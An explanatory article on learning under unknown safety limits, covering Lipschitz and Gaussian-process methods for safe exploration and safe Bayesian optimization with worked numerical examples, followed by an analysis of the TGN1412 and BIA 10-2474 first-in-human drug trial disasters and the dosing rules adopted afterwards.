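# Learning Under Unknown Safety Limits in Medical and Engineering Experiments

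## Why finding the safety limits means testing near them

Safe exploration means learning about a system by experiment when some experiments would do harm and nobody knows beforehand which ones. It comes up when someone must choose a setting (a drug dose, a stimulation current, a fuel pressure, the gain of a robot's controller) and the patient or machine tolerates only part of the range. Medicine has dealt with it mainly through trial protocols and ethical rules, while engineers increasingly use algorithms that pick each test based on earlier results. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) surveyed these algorithms in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* and found them scattered over several research fields. The algorithms all aim to avoid inputs that cause an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life.

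Finding safety limits is hard because the tests that show where a limit lies tend to be those close to it, where an error does the most harm. An experimenter who uses only settings that everyone already trusts causes no harm but learns little about the others.

### A patient and a pressure system

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) takes its medical example from rehabilitation after spinal cord injury. Physicians can apply many different stimulation patterns through an array of electrodes implanted over the patient's spinal cord. Some patterns help recovery, while others might cause severe discomfort or physical harm. The physicians cannot predict the effect of a new pattern. They have to try it and measure the patient's reaction, so the patient suffers if they choose wrongly.

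The engineering case is a high-pressure fluid system, an example from *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024). To model such a system accurately, engineers must vary its inputs and record the response. They know the highest pressure the hardware can withstand, ψ_max, but not which changes to the inputs will produce it. Zimmer and colleagues convert each pressure reading ψ into a safety value, z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ), where λ sets how quickly z falls as the pressure nears its maximum. The value of z is close to 1 at low pressure, 0.63 at one λ below the maximum, 0 at the maximum, and negative above it.

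The engineers therefore get a warning as they approach the limit, but some experiments give none. Kim and colleagues describe problems in which the experimenter learns only whether a test violated the constraint, not by how much, for instance because the unsafe test breaks off the measurement. The experimenter can then get very close to the limit without a single violation or any other sign that it is near.

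### The formal problem, and two things it cannot do without

Let x be the setting, g(x) the resulting safety quantity and h the threshold. A test meets the safety constraint if g(x) ≥ h. The experimenter chooses x₁, x₂ and so on in turn, using the noisy readings from earlier tests, and must keep g(xₜ) ≥ h at every step t. If g were known, the experimenter could check each setting before testing it. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, study the harder case where both g and the set of safe settings are unknown before testing.

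Sui and colleagues call this a "hopeless task" unless the experimenter assumes something about g. Without any information, the first test, x₁, is a blind guess, so every method starts from a seed set of one or more settings that the experimenter knows or assumes to be safe. These settings can perform very badly. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that should reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Controller settings that barely move the arm don't get it to the target, but they are safe and allow a first measurement. A seed can also come from a simulation, even if the simulation is too inaccurate to find the best setting.

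To move beyond the seed set, the experimenter has to assume that similar settings behave alike. If g could be any function, even a thousand good readings would not show that an untested setting is safe, because some function fits all of them and drops below h at that setting. The simplest way to state the assumption is with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much g can change per unit of distance between settings. If the safety value at a tested setting x′ is g(x′), the value at another setting x is at least g(x′) − L·d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. When this lower bound is at or above h, the experimenter can certify x as safe without testing it. The settings certified this way, together with the seed, form the safe set.

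Baumann and colleagues prefer this assumption to its main alternative, a bound on the norm of g in an abstract function space, because engineers can more easily form an idea of a maximum slope. Recent work still has both requirements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), which concerns an agent moving between the states of an unknown environment, assumes a starting set known to be safe and a known Lipschitz constant.

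### A worked example

Suppose the true safety function is g(x) = 1 − 0.8x and the threshold is 0, so the true limit is x = 1.25. The experimenter knows neither the function nor the limit, but assumes that L = 2 and that x = 0 is safe. For now, the measurements are exact.

The first test, at x = 0, gives g = 1. Since g can fall by at most 2 per unit of x, it cannot reach 0 before x = 0.5, so every point up to 0.5 joins the safe set. The next test is at the new edge, x = 0.5.

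| Test | Setting | Reading of g | New certified limit | Distance left to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.216 | 1.088 | 0.162 |

Each test shrinks the remaining distance to the true limit by a factor of 0.6, which is 1 minus the ratio of the true slope (0.8) to the assumed maximum slope (2). The reading shrinks by the same factor, so the safety margin narrows at the same rate as the estimate of the limit improves. Ten tests bring the certified limit to within 0.01 of the true one. With a more cautious assumed maximum slope of L = 8, the factor would be 0.9 and the experimenter would need 46 tests.

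The experimenter can extend the certified limit furthest by testing at its edge. After the first test, any setting between 0 and 0.5 is available. A test at x in that range moves the limit to 0.5 + 0.6x, so a test at 0.25 extends it to 0.65 and a test at 0.5 extends it to 0.8. Bottero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without the Lipschitz rule. They calculated how much a test at one setting reduces the uncertainty about whether another setting is safe. In their illustration, the reduction grew as the test moved closer to the uncertain setting and fell to zero around settings already measured. Their method therefore began with tests on the boundary of the safe set and turned to the interior later, when tests there were more informative.

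Measurement error makes the expansion stop earlier. If every reading may be off by 0.1, the experimenter has to subtract 0.1 before extending the safe set, so the expansion stops where g equals 0.1, at x = 1.125. The settings between 1.125 and 1.25 are safe, but the experimenter can't certify them with that measurement error. Averaging repeated tests at the same setting can recover part of this range. If the average has an error of 0.05, the expansion stops at about 1.19.

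Sui and colleagues turned this into a general definition. Starting from a set S, they add every setting x for which some x′ in S satisfies g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ε is the remaining measurement error, and repeat the step until it adds no new settings. The result, called the reachable set, contains every setting the experimenter can ever certify from the given seed.

If the experimenter instead assumes L = 0.5, which is less than the true slope, the reading at 0 is again 1, but the same rule certifies everything up to x = 2, where g is −0.6. The error occurs in the first step, before any bad reading could reveal it, and the experimenter's next test at the supposed edge violates the constraint. A constant that is too small can therefore cause the harm the procedure is meant to prevent, whereas one that is too large slows the experiment. The readings near the seed look the same in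 either case.

### Safe settings that stay out of reach

The reachable set can be much smaller than the set of all safe settings. If unsafe settings separate two safe regions, a search that begins in one will not cross to the other, because each step certifies a setting only if the whole neighbourhood between it and a tested point is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) therefore state that the proper target is the best safe setting within reach of the seed, since it is in general impossible to find the best one overall without ever testing an unsafe setting.

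The choice of initial set matters for the same reason. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that a poor choice combined with cautious exploration can confine the search to a small region, so that it returns only the best setting there.

A seed set can give the learner no information about the safety limit. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) considered a constraint of the form f·a ≤ 0, where a is the chosen action and f is an unknown vector of length at most 1. The seed set contains only a = 0. That action satisfies the constraint for every f, so its result gives no information about f, and the learner repeats it forever. In the terms of the worked example, the safety margin at this seed is zero, so no step of any size is defensible. If the constraint leaves some slack b and the seed set contains every action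 of length up to b, learning becomes possible, and Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm for it.

They also proved a more general limit. In some problems, a learner could know a set of safe actions perfectly and still be unable to extend it, because each action outside the set is unsafe under some function consistent with that knowledge. If a better action lies outside the set, every method that respects the constraint falls short of it by at least a fixed amount in every round.

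### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

The Lipschitz rule uses one number, the steepest slope that g could have anywhere. Most of the algorithms use a richer model, the Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every setting. It starts from a probability distribution over whole curves. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at two settings vary together, and for the usual kernels this relationship weakens with distance. Each reading makes curves that pass near it more probable and others less so. The uncertainty is small close to tested settings, where the probable curves agree, and grows farther away, where they differ more.

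After n tests with readings y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the prediction μₙ(x) and the variance σₙ²(x) of a process with prior mean zero are

μₙ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested setting, K is the table of kernel values among the tested settings, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, in which tests at similar settings count most. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls by the amount the tests explain. The readings y do not appear in the second formula, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on where the experimenter has tested, not on the results.

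A confidence bound is the lowest or highest value that the model leaves plausible at a setting, μₙ(x) − βσₙ(x) or μₙ(x) + βσₙ(x), where β sets how cautious the bound is. The safe set then consists of the settings whose lower bound is at or above h. (SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, combines such bounds with the Lipschitz rule.)

The single reading g(0) = 1 from the worked example illustrates this. A common kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), in which the length scale ℓ sets how far similarity extends. With ℓ = 1, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the model predicts 0.96 at x = 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the lower bound is 0.43 and the setting counts as safe. The lower bound reaches 0 at about x = 0.46, close to the 0.5 of the Lipschitz rule. With ℓ = 3, the same reading makes settings up to about 1.38 count as safe, past the true limit of 1.25.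 The length scale thus has the same role as L, and assuming too much smoothness again lets unsafe settings count as safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) cites hardware tests in which wrongly specifying such parameters led to safety violations.

### What the experimenter wants from the tests

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting in few tests, using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to guide the choice of each test. Stenger and colleagues distinguish two versions that people easily confuse. In constrained Bayesian optimization, only the final answer must meet the constraint, and tests along the way may violate it. This is usually acceptable for an engineer tuning a controller so that the finished product does not overshoot its target by too much, since a few bad trial runs do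 no damage. In safe Bayesian optimization, every test must meet the constraint. Their example is a chemical reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value, during tuning or afterwards. The two versions can use identical data and models, but they differ in which settings they allow for the next test.

Safe active learning imposes the same condition on every test, but it aims to build an accurate model rather than find the best setting, so it picks the most informative safe test. The pressure system of Zimmer and colleagues is an example. They note that requiring 100 percent safety would keep their algorithm inside its initial area, so even this cautious kind of experiment accepts some probability of harm, and someone has to decide how much.

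Experiments with a failure budget, which allows a fixed number of violations, fall between the constrained and safe versions. Kim and colleagues treat the budget as part of the problem statement. It is zero where a violation could kill someone, and it can be fairly large where a violation only crashes an expensive simulation.

Accepting failures has advantages. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, let a controller for a simple simulated hovering craft learn its limits partly by breaking them. The craft failed four times in 20 short episodes. The learned safe region still missed 43 percent of the true one, yet the resulting controller differed from the best safe controller by only 2 percent on average, because the limits need to be accurate only where the controller would otherwise go. This also weakens the case for testing near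 the limits, since an experimenter with a definite purpose can leave most of the boundary unexplored. In a related setting, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) describes a trade-off between detecting unsafe actions quickly and limiting exposure to unsafe events. Crashing a simulated craft harms no one, but learning through similar failures with patients would be indefensible.

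### How much a clean record proves, and what a guarantee covers

Suppose six people receive a new treatment and none is harmed. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶, which equals 5 percent when p is 39 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a treatment that harms more than one person in three. Lowering the upper bound on p to 5 percent takes 59 people with no harm, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. Yes-or-no outcomes provide so little information that small groups can rule out only very dangerous treatments. A graded measurement, such as z in the pressure system, can provide much more information per test if the model's assumptions hold.

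A safety guarantee for each test can also be misread as a guarantee for the whole experiment. Suppose each test has a 95 percent probability of satisfying the safety constraint, independently of the others. Over 100 tests, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, and the expected number of violations is five.

One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk among the tests. Zimmer and colleagues proved that limiting each of N test runs to a failure probability of δ/N keeps the probability of any failure in the series at or below δ. For example, a 5 percent limit over 100 runs allows each run a 0.05 percent risk. The runs need not be independent, but the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates must be correct. The rule also requires more caution in each run of a long series than in each run of a short one.

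Sui and colleagues, and later Bottero and colleagues (2024), instead widen the confidence bounds until, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies between them at all settings and in all rounds at once. If it does, every test inside the safe set is safe. The risk comes from a single event, the failure of the bounds, so it does not build up with each test. Bottero and colleagues use the width βₙ = B + R√(2(ln(e/δ) + γₙ)), where B limits how irregular the function can be, R describes the noise and γₙ measures how much n tests can reveal under the chosen kernel. A stricter δ widens the bounds fairly little. If γₙ is ignored, reducing the risk for the whole campaign from 10 percent to 0.1 percent raises the second term from 2.6R to 4.0R. Setting B is harder, because experimenters seldom know its value. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications simply set β to 2 or 3, which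 is still cautious but often gives up the formal guarantee.

Some published guarantees cover each test but not the whole campaign. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven rotating arm keeps balanced upright. Their theorem applies to each iteration separately, with the probability of safety set at 90 percent. The permitted risk over the 20 iterations adds up to 200 percent, so the theorem by itself gives no guarantee for the series as a whole. No violation occurred, which suggests that the real risk per test was well below the permitted 10 percent, but the evidence is weak. By the rule that applied to the six patients, 20 independent tests without a violation exclude only violation rates above 14 percent.

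## First tests of new drugs in people: the TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 trials

When investigators first give a new drug to people, they have no human data for choosing a safe dose, so their seed set has to come from tests on animals and laboratory cells. They usually recruit healthy volunteers in small groups, give most of each group the drug and the rest a placebo, and raise the dose from one group to the next as long as nobody falls seriously ill.

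In two trials, the investigators badly misjudged the highest safe dose. In London in 2006, the first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 was far above it. In Rennes in 2015, volunteers tolerated single doses of up to 100 mg of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. In January 2016, six other volunteers took 50 mg every day. One of them died, and two still had neurological symptoms when they left hospital.

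### TGN1412: a starting dose derived from monkeys

TGN1412 is an antibody that binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells. To become active, a T cell normally also needs a signal through the receptor that recognizes foreign material, but TGN1412 activated T cells without that signal. The company TeGenero hoped that the antibody would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions, and so help people with autoimmune diseases.

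According to Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010), monkeys received 50 mg/kg every week for four weeks without apparent harm. This dose, the highest tested, became the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). The first volunteers were to receive 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of that dose.

A 500-fold margin protects people only if they are less than 500 times as sensitive to the drug as monkeys. TeGenero thought the two species were very similar because the part of CD28 outside the cell supposedly had the same sequence in both. According to Attarwala, the company's trial documents cited no evidence for this, and later work found differences of up to 4 percent in the part of the receptor that TGN1412 binds to.

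A first dose can also be calculated from what the drug does, rather than from the dose that harms an animal. In a presentation on calculating first doses, Sims estimated that about 0.001 mg/kg of TGN1412 would occupy 10 percent of a person's CD28 receptors. Assume that binding follows the usual saturation curve, in which occupancy equals c/(c + K) for a drug concentration c and a constant K, and that concentration rises in proportion to dose. Ten percent occupancy then means c = K/9. The volunteers received a dose 100 times higher, which gives c = 11.1K and an occupancy of 92 percent. TeGenero regarded this dose as cautious, but it stimulated the receptors almost as strongly as the drug could.

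### Six doses in one hour

The contract research company Parexel ran the TGN1412 trial on 13 March 2006 in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Six of the eight men received the drug and two received saline. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men in intensive care, reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given 10 minutes apart. The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007).

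Severe headaches set in 50 to 90 minutes after the TGN1412 infusion, so the dosing schedule left staff almost no time to see the first man's reaction and stop dosing the others. Attarwala writes that the first man was already unwell when the last man received the drug.

The men had a cytokine storm, in which activated immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins that inflame the whole body. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours their lungs and kidneys were failing, and all six went into intensive care, where they needed machines to filter their blood. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, though *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, mentions permanent injury to some.

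The clearest laboratory sign was a fall in lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. The men's median count dropped from 1,860 to 60 per cubic millimetre within eight hours. Under the protocol, the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were deteriorating.

TeGenero had considered a cytokine reaction possible. One of the expert letters to the ethics committee, written on the company's notepaper, described the risk as low but did not rule it out. The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next.

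### Why the animal and cell tests missed the reaction

TGN1412 binds poorly to rodent CD28, so researchers had tested equivalent antibodies in rodents. *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues, 2009) later showed why these antibodies had looked harmless. In normal mice, regulatory T cells suppressed the reaction quickly enough to hide the hazard. When the team removed those cells before giving the antibody, inflammatory cytokines spread through the animals' bodies.

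*Living in LALA land?* points to differences between monkeys and humans in how their cells express CD28 as a reason the monkey tests did not predict the human reaction. It adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to separate receptors. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* concludes that in people the drug activated effector memory T cells, which also carry CD28, along with the regulatory T cells it was meant to activate. The usual cell tests did not reveal this. Researchers later developed an assay that first restores T cells to their original reactivity, which allowed them to measure the cytokine response in the laboratory.

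There were some hints before the trial. Treated monkeys had moderately raised levels of several cytokines, though no symptoms. The Royal Statistical Society also found it surprising that a drug aimed at CD28, which most T cells carry, would act selectively on regulatory cells, and suggested that the failure to explore this may have been the root cause. But doing the standard tests more diligently might not have been enough. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of immune drugs, reports that the explanation took six years to work out. The British government's expert group under Gordon Duff provisionally concluded that the preclinical studies had met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*.

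The antibody later returned to trials as TAB08. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412* describes TAB08 as the same drug under a new name, while *In or out of control*, a review of regulatory T cells, describes it as a further engineered version. Investigators used the new assay and started at a far lower dose. Healthy volunteers released interleukin-10, a cytokine that indicates active regulatory T cells, and trials in people with rheumatoid arthritis followed. The drug had the effect TeGenero had wanted, but at doses well below the company's original starting dose.

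### BIA 10-2474: safe single doses and harmful repeated ones

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to treat pain with the drug and hired Biotrial, a research centre in Rennes, to run the first human trial. The French medicines agency (ANSM) afterwards convened a committee of experts, whose findings are in the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016).

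The trial's first dose was 0.25 mg, about one four-hundredth of the dose that animal studies suggested people could tolerate. Eight groups took single doses rising to 100 mg, and nobody had a serious reaction. Further groups were to take 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg daily for ten days. The groups taking up to 20 mg completed the course without serious harm.

The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose at 8 the next morning, before the first volunteer's brain scan results were available. Biotrial stopped dosing later that day. The first volunteer was brain-dead within three days of falling ill. Two others still had problems with coordination and memory when they left hospital, two had mild or unclear symptoms and recovered, and one reported no symptoms.

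The size of each dose alone does not explain the result, since other people had taken twice as much at once. The single-dose groups could not test the effect of taking the drug again before the body had cleared the previous dose. To see how much this can matter, suppose the body, or some tissue in it, loses a constant fraction of the drug each day. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the drug to disappear.

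| Schedule | Total taken | Peak amount, half-life 10 h | Peak amount, half-life 24 h | Peak amount, half-life 48 h | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg | No |
| 20 mg daily, 10 days | 200 mg | 25 mg | 40 mg | 66 mg | No |
| 50 mg daily, 5 days | 250 mg | 62 mg | 97 mg | 141 mg | Yes |

In volunteers given a single 100 mg dose, the drug's half-life in the blood averaged about 10 hours. With that half-life, 50 mg a day would produce a lower peak amount in the body than the single 100 mg dose, which volunteers had already tolerated. With a half-life above about 25 hours, the daily schedule would produce the higher peak. If the half-life were two days, the 50 mg daily schedule, which harmed volunteers, would be the only one to bring the amount in the body above 100 mg, which would fit the pattern of injuries.

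The table is only an illustration, but several findings suggest that the drug or its effects lasted longer than the single-dose blood data implied. In the 50 mg group, the drug concentration in the blood just before each dose was still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses. FAAH activity had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, when the drug had almost vanished from the blood. The dose that animals tolerated was also lower in the three-month studies than in the four-week studies, falling from 100 to 25 mg/kg a day in mice and from 50 to 20 mg/kg a day in dogs.

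### Errors in the dose schedule

The committee found the planned maximum dose of 100 mg defensible on the animal data, from which it calculated its own limit of 96 mg. But the human data should have changed the plan. Bial's animal studies implied that 10 to 40 mg would block FAAH completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg blocked it almost completely. Higher doses could add little to the intended effect, while any unintended effects could keep growing. The committee called a maximum at least 20 times the effective dose "absolutely excessive" and noted that nobody had revised the plan.

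The dose steps also grew larger when they should have become smaller. The daily dose doubled from 2.5 to 5 mg, where the risk was low, but rose by a factor of 2.5 from 20 to 50 mg. The plan based each increase on blood data from two groups earlier, so the move to 50 mg relied on data from the 10 mg group. Those data could not show that exposure began to rise faster than the dose at about 20 mg. The calculations also used group averages, which hide the few people who clear a drug slowly.

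BIA 10-2474 acts on the brain, but the protocol included no cognitive tests or neuropsychological interviews, which astonished the committee. Two volunteers in the 10 mg group had brief episodes of blurred vision. The monitoring committee did not consider these relevant, and the symptom did not recur at higher doses. No one can know whether better tests would have found a warning, but without them, the lack of recorded problems at 20 mg was weak evidence that the drug was safe for the brain.

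### What remains uncertain about the cause

Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, argued that a rare individual sensitivity could not explain injuries in five of six people, and that the pattern suggested an effect of concentration. They doubted that blocking FAAH itself caused the injuries, since mice without the enzyme thrive. The French committee also concluded, in ANSM's *“FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016), that the mechanism involved more than FAAH inhibition.

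BIA 10-2474 was unusually likely to act on enzymes other than its intended target, FAAH. It inhibited other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to inhibit FAAH, whereas for a comparable Pfizer compound the ratio was about 14,000. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested the drug against only three others in that family.

Evidence from similar drugs supports this explanation. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the American and European regulators both attributed the injuries to off-target toxicity specific to BIA 10-2474, and that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar events. In a later trial, described in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), 112 people took the Pfizer compound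 at 4 mg a day for eight weeks. About 77 percent had an adverse event, compared with 81 percent of those on placebo.

The delay until day five is harder to explain. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the French committee thought the drug had probably built up gradually in the brain, which would account for it. But Rocha and Santos (2022), in *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, found that exposure in the blood on day 10 was less than twice that after the first dose, and concluded that the data did not fully explain the death. The 50 mg group stopped after six days, so the day-10 data can come only from people on 20 mg or less and are weak evidence about the harmful dose. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of dose prediction, nevertheless names off-target effects on lipases, a class of fat-splitting enzymes, as the cause. There is strong evidence that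 the compound was at fault rather than the whole drug class. It is less clear which target mattered most and why people on the same dose fared so differently.

### Starting from the smallest expected effect

The British expert group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 in response to TGN1412 and revised it in 2017 after the Rennes trial. The first version dealt mainly with single doses. The revision, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), also covers repeated dosing and has applied since February 2018.

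The London error was to infer a safe human dose from the dose that monkeys tolerated. The remedy is the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose at which investigators expect any effect in people. They estimate it from receptor binding, tests on human cells and drug activity in animals. For TGN1412, Sims's 10 percent occupancy gives 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the actual dose. (Attarwala states that TeGenero did consider the MABEL approach, which is hard to reconcile with that difference.)

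Under the 2017 guideline, healthy volunteers should start below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active, unless there are strong scientific reasons for a higher one. Investigators base the starting dose on the MABEL, the active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the evidence is, and then usually divide it by a safety factor. The Royal Statistical Society had gone further, asking for a stated level of risk for each dose and an appraisal of its uncertainty. It wanted healthy volunteers excluded from the trial if the assessed risk was high.

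A lower starting dose would not have prevented the injuries in Rennes, because they occurred at a daily dose 200 times higher than the starting dose of 0.25 mg. That starting dose was still less cautious than it looked, since it blocked about half of the FAAH activity.

### One person first, and a long enough wait

In London, the investigators gave the drug to six people before they could know how it affected the first. The Duff group therefore recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to only one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency expects this practice, known as sentinel dosing, in every group, on single or repeated doses, and allows one person on placebo to be treated at the same time. Investigators who want to omit sentinel dosing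 need to give a scientific reason.

The value of dosing one person first depends on how common the harm is. Suppose six people are due to receive a dose that harms each of them with probability p, and the investigators stop if the first one reacts badly. The expected number of people harmed is then p + 5p(1 − p), compared with 6p if all six are dosed together. If the dose harms everyone, as TGN1412 did, the number falls from six to one. At p = 30 percent it falls from 1.8 to 1.35, and at 5 percent it hardly changes.

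The wait between volunteers also has to be longer than the delay before harm appears. Two hours would have been enough in the London trial. The Royal Statistical Society asked researchers to justify a "proper interval" between volunteers in every protocol and to state how long safety-related laboratory results would take.

For the Rennes trial, Bial's *Study Protocol BIA-102474-101* (2015) provided for a sentinel pair in the first single-dose group, with one person receiving the drug and one receiving placebo 24 hours before the rest. In the repeated-dose groups, everyone started together. A sentinel who took a single 50 mg dose would have given no warning, because a single 100 mg dose had already proved harmless. If a sentinel had started the full daily course one day early, the others would have had four doses by the evening of the sentinel's fifth day. To spare the others any doses, the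 sentinel would have had to start at least five days early and be one of those who fell seriously ill.

### Caps and stopping rules

The revised guideline requires a maximum exposure for each part of a trial. For healthy volunteers, this limit should generally stay within the range in which the drug has its intended effect, and it should take account of the point at which the target is fully blocked. Under this rule, the human data from Rennes would have been a reason to stop near 5 mg, so the limit is probably the safeguard most likely to have prevented the injuries. However, the guideline permits higher exposures with a scientific justification.

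A related rule might not have prevented the 50 mg daily doses. Under this rule, single doses should already have produced the exposure that investigators expect from repeated doses before repeated dosing begins. With a half-life of 10 hours, 50 mg a day would have passed this check easily, since people had taken 100 mg at once. Two other provisions address the Rennes errors more directly. Investigators should consider smaller dose increases when exposure may rise faster than the dose, and they should compare the exposure limit with the highest individual reading rather than the group average.

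Stopping rules specify in advance which events end dosing. The Rennes protocol called for the trial to end if four volunteers in a group had severe reactions. If a dose severely harmed 30 percent of the people who took it, this rule would stop only 7 percent of groups with six people on the drug, while a rule requiring a single case would stop 88 percent. The 2017 guideline sets the threshold for healthy volunteers at one serious reaction, or two severe but non-serious ones in the same group.

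Even the stricter rule depends on judgment, because it counts only events that are at least possibly related to the drug. Biotrial apparently did not suspect the drug on the evening the first volunteer fell ill, so it gave the others another dose. An investigator who blames a stroke or an infection could make the same mistake today.

Stopping treatment also helps only if the harm ends when the dosing does. Attarwala describes an earlier trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. A two-to-four-week pilot study in 43 patients had shown no liver damage. In week 13 of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail and the investigators stopped treatment for everyone. Seven more patients then developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

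### The objection that the rules cost time and leave the risk

*The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* records that the revised guideline was controversial enough for a European association of early-phase researchers to meet in 2018 to discuss whether it was disruptive or constructive. The likely delay can be estimated from the Rennes trial, which planned 14 placebo-controlled groups on single or repeated doses. A 24-hour wait in each group would have added about two weeks to a trial that had already run for six months. If a sentinel had completed the full ten-day course before the others started in each of the six repeated-dose groups, the delay would have been about two months.

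Lower starting doses also expose more volunteers to the drug. Going from 0.001 to 0.1 mg/kg by doubling takes seven steps, so with six people on the drug in each group, 42 more volunteers would take it at doses with little or no effect. Investigators can reduce this number by taking larger steps at the bottom of the range and smaller ones at the top, the reverse of what happened in Rennes. The guideline also accepts that a very low starting dose may be inappropriate for some patients, which matters in cancer trials.

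The more serious criticism is that the rules cannot remove the risk. A speaker quoted in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* said that it is impossible to screen a drug for every off-target effect. Both trials had official approval, and Bial pointed out that the French experts had found no breach of the rules then in force. But most of the safeguards do not depend on predicting the mechanism. A sentinel would have protected the other five men in London even though nobody could then explain the reaction, and a cap based on FAAH inhibition would have worked in Rennes without any knowledge of the drug's other targets.

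It is difficult to measure whether the rules have made trials safer overall. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* finds that serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare, but *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that systematic data on the risk are also rare. The Royal Statistical Society asked regulators in 2007 to collect and share such data. Even with good records, it would take many years to tell whether trials had become safer. If one first-in-human trial in 1,000 ended in disaster, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no disasters in the next 1,000 trials. It would take about 3,000 trials without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen.

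## What research ethics requires when the risk is unknown

Rules on starting doses, waiting times and exposure caps make a first trial safer, but ethics committees must still decide whether to allow it when nobody can say how likely serious harm is. Their main international guide is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. Its background is *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the 1947 trial of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1979. The US health department provides the full text of the latter in *Read the Belmont Report*.

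| Demand | Nuremberg Code | Belmont Report | Declaration of Helsinki (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior evidence | Animal experiments and knowledge of the disease must justify the experiment | Reviewers check the study's assumptions and compare its risk estimates with known facts | Researchers need a thorough knowledge of the literature and adequate laboratory and, as appropriate, animal results |
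| Minimizing risk | Avoid unnecessary suffering and prepare for even remote possibilities of injury | Cut risks to those the study needs, and ask whether it needs people at all | Take measures to minimize risks and burdens |
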